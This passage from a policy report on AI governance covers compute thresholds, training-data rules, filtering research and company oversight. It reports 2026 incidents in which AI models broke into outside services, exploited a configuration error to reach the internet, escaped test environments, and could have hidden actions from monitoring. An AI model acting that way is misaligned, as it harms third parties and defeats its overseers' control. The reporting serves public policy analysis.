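An operator also can't avoid the threshold just by dividing the work between sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that facilities count together if they share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

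The threshold limits training much more than use. Running the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example takes about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If each chip performed as many operations per second as in training, 750 H100s would produce about 375,000 tokens a second. Chips usually perform fewer operations per second during inference, but a tenth of that token rate would still be enough for about three million 1,000-token answers a day.

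It is uncertain whether BIS has the authority to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. BIS now also maintains that an October 2023 rule barring exports "for an entity" headquartered in China already covered rented computing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. If a court agreed with BIS, data centre operators could be liable for business that they and their lawyers had thought legal.

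Government agencies seem to have been divided. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split.

Janet Egan and Heim, whom Curl and Rozenshtein cite, argue that America should rent chips to Chinese companies instead of selling them, because a cloud firm keeps some control over how its customers use the hardware. It can end a lease, whereas an H200 chip cannot be recalled once it has been sold to a company in China. The argument depends on the cloud firm checking what its customers do and being within reach of American officials. It is weaker for an operator in a third country that earns most of its income from Chinese customers.

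### Who gets the computing power

Export rules deny compute to some users, while public programmes provide it to others, mainly universities and non-profits that can't match the prices large companies pay. The United States is piloting a National AI Research Resource, and the European Union shares supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 NVIDIA chips. A single project using the whole machine could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in just under eight weeks. Because many projects share it, it is better suited to smaller experiments than to competing with the largest developers.

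Sastry and colleagues suggest that such programmes could favour technologies that reduce risk, such as AI for cyberdefence, so that defences arrive before the dangers they are meant to counter. This approach, called differential technological development, requires officials to predict which projects will prove defensive. Free compute also does little for a group that lacks the staff to use it, and publicly funded researchers can take unjustified risks too. Many economists would prefer to give researchers money and let them decide what to buy.

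A few countries, mostly rich ones, host the vast majority of the large cloud firms' AI data centres. Setting chips aside for poorer countries would often achieve little, because a data centre also needs reliable electricity and people who can run it. Sastry and colleagues think reserving part of existing data centres for them at subsidised prices would help sooner.

Governments could also try to change the speed of AI development as a whole. The simplest way would be to cap the number of AI chips produced each year. But prices would rise, users who already struggle to afford compute would suffer most, and chipmakers would invest less in factories that take years to build.

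A more flexible proposal is a "compute reserve", which would buy most or all of the best chips at market prices and release them at a rate it considered safe. If it decided AI was advancing too fast, it might fill half of each order and hold the rest for at least six months. In the meantime it could rent out the stored chips for less risky work, recovering some of their cost as they became outdated. Sastry and colleagues compare the reserve to a central bank, but they doubt whether anyone should have so much power over an entire technology.

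Another proposal would pool compute in an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Rival states could increase their contributions step by step. The more compute each state contributed, the less likely it would be to have a hidden project of similar size. The difficulty is that there is no agreement on who would control the laboratory.

Power permits already influence where and when compute becomes available. A large cluster needs so much electricity that an authority can stop a finished data centre from running by withholding a grid connection. The pause in Texas in August 2026 is a recent example. Like chip controls, this lever is blunt, and developers can avoid it by moving to another state or generating their own power.

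### Capability from outside the model

Training thresholds are based on the assumption that what a model can do depends mainly on how it was trained. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, that this is becoming less true. They describe three sources of capability that a developer's pre-release tests may miss.

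Inference gain comes from letting a model compute for longer or make more attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Systems gain comes from software around the model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such system to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Asset gain comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data on weapons or pathogens. Outsiders can't test asset gain, so its size is hard to estimate.

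All three are cheap compared with training a leading model, at least for someone who already has the software or data. A developer may therefore test a model, find it safe and release it, only for others to get more out of it than the tests did. Developers can improve their tests by asking what someone with given resources could achieve in a given time, and by testing again after release. Goemans and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, so they propose governing at four further levels:

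| Level | Whom or what it covers | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Companies that build much more capable products on top of models | Tests of a coding assistant that far exceeds its base model | Finding the few that matter among many |
| Entity | The organisation as a whole | Internal review before a company offers longer reasoning | Can become a paper exercise; reaches open-weight models poorly |
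| Agent | What AI agents may do and how they interact | Unique identifiers and limits on access | Tests of a single model miss how agents behave together |
| Cloud | The computers on which models run | Checks on customers and on unusual use | Privacy, cost and confidential workloads |

They also want society to become more resilient, for example by having firms that make synthetic DNA screen their orders, since some misuse will get past every level.

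This could be hard at the cloud level. The 400-billion-weight model needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reason through a problem for a million tokens, about one part in 45 million of the compute that trained it. One H100 could do that much computing in roughly half an hour, though a model of this size would be spread over several. A cloud firm that looked only for surges in computing would be unlikely to notice. Goemans and colleagues share this doubt and suggest combining weak signals. For example, if a program that scans for dangerous content flagged something just as a customer's compute use jumped, the firm might have grounds to inspect a small part of its logs, unless it had verified that the customer did such work legitimately. They concede that nobody has examined in depth whether this would be legal, affordable or technically possible.

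Critics reply that the base model still limits what a system can do. Many of the best-known successes of added software, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that rules for those models still target the most important factor. The history of inference gain also supports the critics, because longer reasoning helped earlier models little until developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers during training, to make them better at it.

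Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models remain necessary. They argue that even if the best models set the upper limit on capability, cheaper ways to improve weaker models let more people do something dangerous. This is persuasive for dangers that arise with models well below the frontier, such as some kinds of hacking, but less so for capabilities that only the best models have. Nine of the 11 contributors work for Google DeepMind. If the rules covered more than models, its parent company would share some responsibility with other firms, although Google would also face new duties as a cloud provider.

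The paper gives examples of these gains but does not estimate their share of recent progress. It recommends that researchers measure how much a base model's performance improves with more inference or better software. A regulator can allow for a small, stable improvement by lowering the training threshold, but no single threshold will fit if the improvement varies widely between products.

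## How far can AI be governed through its data?

Two models trained with the same number of operations fall on the same side of a compute threshold, even if one learned from novels and the other from virology papers. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability could instead try to keep the relevant data from developers, or get them to leave it out of training.

How far AI can be governed through its data depends on the kind of data. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, uses trillions of tokens of mostly web text, which anyone with a web crawler can collect. Later stages use smaller sets of specialist data, such as worked answers by doctors or lawyers. Developers also train models on people's ratings and in environments, which are programs that set a task and score each attempt. The attempts become new training data, so there is no finished dataset for outsiders to inspect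 before training. Any of these sources may contain personal data or hazardous scientific data, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus spread. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation.

| Kind of data | Who can withhold it | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Publishers and website owners, in part | US courts have not settled the copyright question; the EU requires a public summary |
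| Specialist and fine-tuning data | Publishers and data firms | Contracts and copyright; one US appeal ruling against a developer |
| Environments and feedback | Developers and their suppliers | Mostly contracts and trade secrets |
| Personal data | The people it describes, where privacy law gives them rights | European law requires a legal basis for using it |
| Hazardous scientific data | Laboratories, funders and journals | Mostly proposals; a US duty covers defence-funded biology |
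| Outputs of a stronger model | The developer that sells access | Terms of service forbid it; members of Congress have proposed sanctions |

### Copyright

Developers usually copy a text to train on it, so copyright owners can sue them. US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) found that, as of 5 November 2026, no US court had settled whether training qualifies as fair use.

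In June 2025 a judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, as was its scanning of print copies it had bought. He did not excuse the copies it had downloaded from pirate websites. Anthropic settled those claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 before fees for each of about 482,000 works, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) notes that authors can still sue over the model's outputs, later conduct and books missing from the agreed list. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another Californian judge ruled for Meta, but only because the 13 authors suing it had offered too little evidence that AI would flood the market for their books. He added that such copying would often be illegal.

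The first US federal appeal ruling on AI training and fair use went against the developer. On 29 September 2026 the court held that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by using 2,243 summaries of legal points from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a rival search tool. ROSS could have used the judgments for free, but the summaries were easier. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court also considered the damage to a growing market for licensing such summaries as training data. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) predicts that lawyers will cite this point in other AI cases because it treats a missed licence fee as a harm. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI because the tool only returned existing passages. OpenAI has asked a court in New York to rule that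 its own training is fair use.

European courts have also disagreed. The Munich court discussed in the first section held OpenAI liable for its training as well as its model's output. In November 2025, a London judge ruled that an image model from Stability AI was not an "infringing copy", because it stored no copyrighted works. Getty Images, which had sued the company, dropped its main claim during the trial. *Publishers versus AI* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Getty had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Developers may therefore be able to avoid a strict copyright law by training elsewhere.

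### Personal data and public summaries

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest", for using personal data. In December 2024 the board of European data protection authorities advised that a legitimate interest can cover AI training if it outweighs the rights of the people concerned. It also advised that regulators may order a developer to delete a model trained on unlawfully used data. The US Federal Trade Commission had already used this remedy in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition algorithms built with users' photographs.

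Deletion is a harsher remedy than a fine because the developer loses what it gained from the data. But it can't work once a developer has published the weights, so what developers remove from the data beforehand matters more. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer of Beam, which was released in November 2026, removed duplicate passages, which models are more likely to memorise, and scrubbed sensitive personal information from all its pre-training data.

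The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The Commission's template asks most developers to name the top 10 per cent of web domains they scraped, measured by volume. These requirements took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

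Compliance was poor at first. In late August the EU's AI Office sent formal questions to more than 30 companies that had published no summary and had not joined its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, but the legal duties apply whether or not they sign. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, while X accepted only the chapter on safety and security and Meta did not sign.

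None of these rules targets dangerous knowledge. A developer can lawfully train on a virology paper that has an open licence and contains no personal data, and paying an author doesn't change what a model can do. A list of domains may show that a developer used a scientific archive, but not which papers the developer kept.

The rules may still improve safety indirectly. A developer that expects lawsuits has a reason to record where its data came from, and those records make it easier to find and remove hazardous material. Scrubbing personal details also makes a model less useful to stalkers and fraudsters. But a detailed public list of training data gives copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit, so developers have good reason to disclose little unless the law requires more. Licence fees also favour the richest companies.

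### Removing hazardous material before training

The most direct use of data as a safety lever is to filter it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained without hazardous biology still lacks that knowledge after someone downloads the weights and tries to teach it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. By the formula in the first section, each needed about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than one four-hundredth of the European threshold.

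The filter used key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. A program flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of those in pre-training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. The milder version sent flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier, a model trained to recognise hazardous text, and removed only about 5 per cent of that stage's documents. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the compute that training took.

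O'Brien and colleagues measured the loss with a public set of questions related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46 per cent on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version that presented each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent decline on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

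O'Brien and colleagues also tried retraining the filtered models on the kind of text that had been filtered out, using up to 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. The models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with the best post-training safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training.

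Filtering failed when the dangerous information came from outside the model. The filtered models could answer questions about a hazardous paper if someone put its abstract in the prompt, as a search tool might. Combining retraining with supplied text defeated every defence in the study. The models were small, and the questions tested relatively harmless facts as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Filtering seems to work better for limiting what models know than for shaping how they behave, since another team's models trained on less toxic text did not consistently resist attacks better.

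A follow-up from October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It tests models with 8 million to 3 billion weights that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Some were trained without viral proteins. Filtering worked better as models grew. At the largest size, it lowered the correlation between a model's predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124, while results for other proteins hardly changed. Most of the drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the influenza family, the drop was only 0.018, so the filter gave little protection there.

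Retraining on the missing sequences also restored the lost performance, even in the largest model, for $47 to $79 of computing time. This took less than 0.5 per cent of the original training compute. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of one of O'Brien's retraining runs at about $50, so even the more resistant language models were cheap to attack for anyone with suitable data.

Getting that data may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology questions and documents they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and that truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. In Maiwald's experiment, however, the missing sequences came from a public database. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as promising, especially for broad fields of knowledge, but warns of high costs and filtering errors in very large datasets.

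### Distillation

Developers can't easily withhold a model's answers, because their business is selling them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of the training text in the first section's example. A small amount of data can be valuable if it contains a strong model's reasoning.

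Terms of service are the main legal barrier to distillation. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a developer can't easily claim copyright in what its model writes. Suing for breach of contract is difficult when the customer is abroad and used a false name. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation in breach of such terms, often through grey-market resellers. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), recommends that developers share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. Altered answers could also mislead honest customers who are wrongly suspected.

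China rejects the accusations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds that companies can buy records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, which checks on new customers would not catch. A bill proposed in the US House in April 2026 would have the government identify offenders in China and Russia and consider sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

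Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. This is plausible, though those safeguards should also keep some of the most dangerous answers out of the data used for distillation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preventing distillation. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse US developers of training on others' work without permission.

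### Published data and scarce data

The third section rated data as harder to detect and withhold than compute. That is true of data that are already public, and Maiwald's cheap retraining shows the consequence. But some data don't exist yet and are expensive to produce. A 2025 report from the US National Academies found that no known dataset could train a model to design a completely new virus, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. Whoever funds the experiments to produce such a dataset can set conditions before anyone publishes the results.

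In February 2026, more than 100 researchers proposed in the journal *Science* that public access be restricted for a narrow band of new pathogen data, while most biological data stays open. The restrictions would resemble those under which hospitals and research agencies let approved researchers use sensitive health records. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the researchers, acknowledges in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) that no expert-backed framework yet identifies which datasets are dangerous. Access rules also have limits even when officials choose the right data. According to a RAND study summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, they are expected to stop some individuals with few resources but not states or other well-equipped groups.

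The ROSS case shows how withholding data can fail. Thomson Reuters refused to license its summaries, so ROSS got material based on them through a third party. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020 and won a partial judgment in February 2025, but ROSS had stopped operating by the time an appeal court upheld the judgment in 2026. A publisher can still collect damages after years of litigation, but a court can't undo the release of pathogen data. Withholding is therefore a strong lever only before the first leak or publication, and it works best for small datasets that few people hold.

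Governments can also influence developers by supplying data. The National Academies recommended new national collections of biological data with clear records of their origin. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 gave the Defense Department a year to set standards that make biological data from its research usable for AI. Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) reports that these standards must include several levels of access control, so they can both help researchers and restrict sensitive results. For general text, the research group EleutherAI and its partners in 2025 published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed material. Such collections give developers an alternative to pirated books, but they don't prevent anyone from adding hazardous data from elsewhere.

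## Which levers act on the companies that build the models?

A developer that has enough chips and data must still decide whether to start a training run, how closely to watch it and when to stop. The company's managers and directors make these decisions. Governments can influence these decisions by imposing legal duties, and developers sometimes make public promises about them.

### Boards, safety frameworks and internal audit

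A company's board can dismiss the chief executive, which makes it the highest authority inside the company. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. The board had the legal authority to remove him but couldn't run the company without its staff.

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations. Directors of these companies must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore give up profit for safety, but the law doesn't specify how much. In Delaware, where both companies are registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests.

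Who chooses the directors may matter more. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. A non-profit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and one of the foundation's committees can stop a model's release.

Day-to-day decisions depend more on the safety framework, which is a set of conditional promises. A company might promise that if tests show a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, it will protect the weights against well-equipped thieves before it continues. The promise works only if the tests detect that ability and someone has the authority to stop the project.

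The people who run the tests often report to managers who want the model finished. An internal audit team can reduce this conflict of interest if it reports directly to the board. It can check whether the tests took place on time and who approved any exceptions. But it mainly checks whether staff followed the framework, so it helps little if the framework is weak.

### The pledge to pause and the pauses of 2026

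Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include an unusually strong promise to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and introduced published safety roadmaps and risk reports. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

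The argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone may just lose its position to a less careful rival. But a company is most tempted to cut corners when competition is close, so a promise that lapses under competition offers little protection. Anthropic wrote the promise itself and could withdraw it without anyone's permission.

Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work anyway. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the first trigger at OpenAI was the July break-in, in which its models hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately barred frontier models in its research clusters from runs in which they could execute code.

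OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it tested its defences and extended its monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gives 28 August as the restart date.

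Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The company reported in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's August repairs didn't prevent another incident. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found, cut off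 internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

These events show that developers can stop valuable work quickly. OpenAI wrote that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But each pause followed an incident, and the company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. The pauses were also short, so they don't show whether a developer would stop for a year while its rivals carried on, the situation Anthropic's old pledge was meant for.

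A company also can't respond to a problem it hasn't noticed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

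Both incidents at OpenAI began before release, when many safety rules don't yet apply. The company announced in August that it would rewrite its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

### Duties that governments can impose

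Disclosure is the lightest duty, because a developer that has to publish its safety framework or test results still decides how much risk to accept. California's SB 53 goes slightly further by punishing a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. This makes the framework enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less in it. The company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

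What a developer must report depends on how the law defines an incident. SB 53 covers loss of control over a model if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in at another company that injures nobody may therefore not qualify, even if regulators could learn a lot from it about the developer's security.

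Whistleblower protection helps when a company hides or overlooks a problem that its staff know about. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. These rules place little burden on a careful company, but they can't reveal a danger that the staff have missed.

An independent audit adds an outside check, but it works only if the auditor can see confidential information and can afford to lose the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Including systems matters because an auditor who examines only a model may miss what added software enables it to do. Brundage and colleagues think the exact threshold for requiring an audit matters less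 than whether regulators can change it.

Licensing is stricter because the developer needs permission before it acts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which only developers that submitted to oversight could train potentially risky systems. Access to the latest chips could depend on taking part, so a company that refused would find it hard to train a leading model. Registration is a milder version, in which a developer has to tell the authorities that it exists and what it is building but doesn't need their approval.

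*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses nuclear power as its example of the strictest oversight. Each plant needs its own licence and has inspectors on site continuously, and operators need formal training and security clearances. The paper also describes milder options, such as requiring a chief risk officer who reports to the board, but doesn't endorse any particular level of oversight.

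Supervisors need some power over the developers they supervise. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* cites a proposal to let supervisors prohibit, delay, modify or undo the deployment of a frontier model. It argues that without the threat of punishment, supervisors could be well informed about a disaster but unable to prevent it.

The supervisor can be a private body instead of a government department. Stockbrokers in the United States must follow rules made by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is private but overseen by the government. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a similar body for AI. Its rules would bind all frontier developers, who could appeal first to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The attraction is that people who understand the technology would write the rules. Critics fear that the companies would capture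 the body or that it would stifle them.

Public ownership gives a government the most control if it owns enough voting shares to choose the directors, because it could then halt a project without passing a new law. A small stake doesn't bring this power. In August 2025, for example, the US government agreed to take about 10 per cent of Intel without a seat on the board. Full ownership would create a conflict of interest, because the government would be supervising its own company and might want its models for the military.

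### Rules in California, New York and the European Union

The laws that apply to frontier developers mostly impose the lighter duties. The table lists the EU's AI Act together with its voluntary code of practice.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they owe | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A published framework, release reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
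| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds | A published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models; the safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment, security, outside evaluation in many cases, and incident reports within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Act | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

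The penalties differ far more than the duties. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Even a company with $500 million in revenue would lose only 0.2 per cent of it by paying the Californian maximum. The publicity and the risk of stricter laws may deter such a company more than the fine.

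The European code also goes further on outside evaluation. A signatory with a systemic-risk model must have independent experts test it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot while few evaluators have the necessary skills and security arrangements.

Legislators in other states have considered similar bills, including SB 315 in Illinois and HB 286 in Utah. The Utah bill used California's compute threshold and put the heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. It would have required those companies to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and allowed whistleblowers to sue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to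 the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate.

### Could federal law override the states?

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute by early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it withheld some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

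In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would pre-empt some state laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to pre-empt those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

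An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force and New York's law is due to start on time. But federal pressure can change state law without formally overriding it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a weaker version before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Utah's bill failed after federal officials sent a letter opposing it.

Congress has considered several versions of pre-emption. A House draft from June 2026 would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower. It covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and it would bar states from creating new duties for AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents.

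In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, for example, New York could probably keep its 72-hour deadline. Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

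Technology companies want one national standard because states may define the same product differently and smaller firms find it harder to comply with many sets of rules. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objects that federal law could stop states from responding to new risks, and told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

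*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Their control of both chambers makes a law that protects stricter state rules more likely, but they would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto.

### Should the law cover the company or the model?

Most of these laws cover developers based on the compute used to train their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that coverage should depend on the company instead. In their example, the law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year.

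The argument starts from the weakness of compute as a measure of a model's capabilities. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that used extra computing when answering questions and outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. It would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month.

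Compute is also becoming harder to count. If a developer uses one model to write training data for another, legislators have to specify whether the computing behind that data counts. They also have to specify how to treat failed runs that restart from an earlier point and models that might keep learning after release. Two states could settle these questions differently, so that the same model is covered in one and not in the other. Annual spending isn't perfectly simple to measure either, but legislators and accountants have more experience with it.

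The more important argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal an algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the monitoring system. Two models might also be fairly safe alone but dangerous when used together, for example if one is a skilled agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous pathogens and the other is weaker but has that knowledge. In the July break-in, too, the developer's control of its test environment mattered as well as the model's abilities.

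Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a medicine that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does next. Drug regulators can therefore concentrate on individual products, but bank regulators also have to watch the whole institution.

Regulating the company could also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers often adjust an existing model or combine several, so a law that requires a report for every new model must define how much change makes a model new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and sooner if it makes a particularly risky decision.

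One objection is that a developer could stay below $1 billion by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat connected companies as one, and that so few companies build frontier models that an attempt to hide would be obvious. Their reply is convincing for a group under common control, but less so for a loose partnership that shares research.

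A spending threshold can also miss dangerous developers. The 10²⁶ FLOP run in the first section would take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A company could therefore train such a model and still spend far less than $1 billion in a year. As methods improve, even smaller companies will be able to build equally capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the risks from models behind the frontier, but they argue that the largest developers would still need special rules.

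The Center for Data Innovation would rather define frontier models by the capabilities that create the risks, and wants a federal agency to keep the definition current. This would match the law more closely to the danger. But developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if these triggered legal duties, so Ball and Ramakrishnan reject such a trigger for now.

Goemans and colleagues support governing companies as one layer among several, but they warn that it works poorly when development is spread across many groups. Entry requirements could also protect established companies from competitors. That risk comes mostly from licensing, because rules that apply only above a high spending threshold exempt small firms.

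SB 53 already combines the two approaches. It uses both a model's training compute and the company's revenue to decide who is covered, and some of its duties concern the company's internal conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a mixed trigger a sensible intermediate step. But revenue and spending can identify different firms. A start-up with no product could spend $2 billion on research and have no revenue, so it would escape most of SB 53's duties but be covered by Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending-based rule.

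### Voluntary commitments and embedded evaluators

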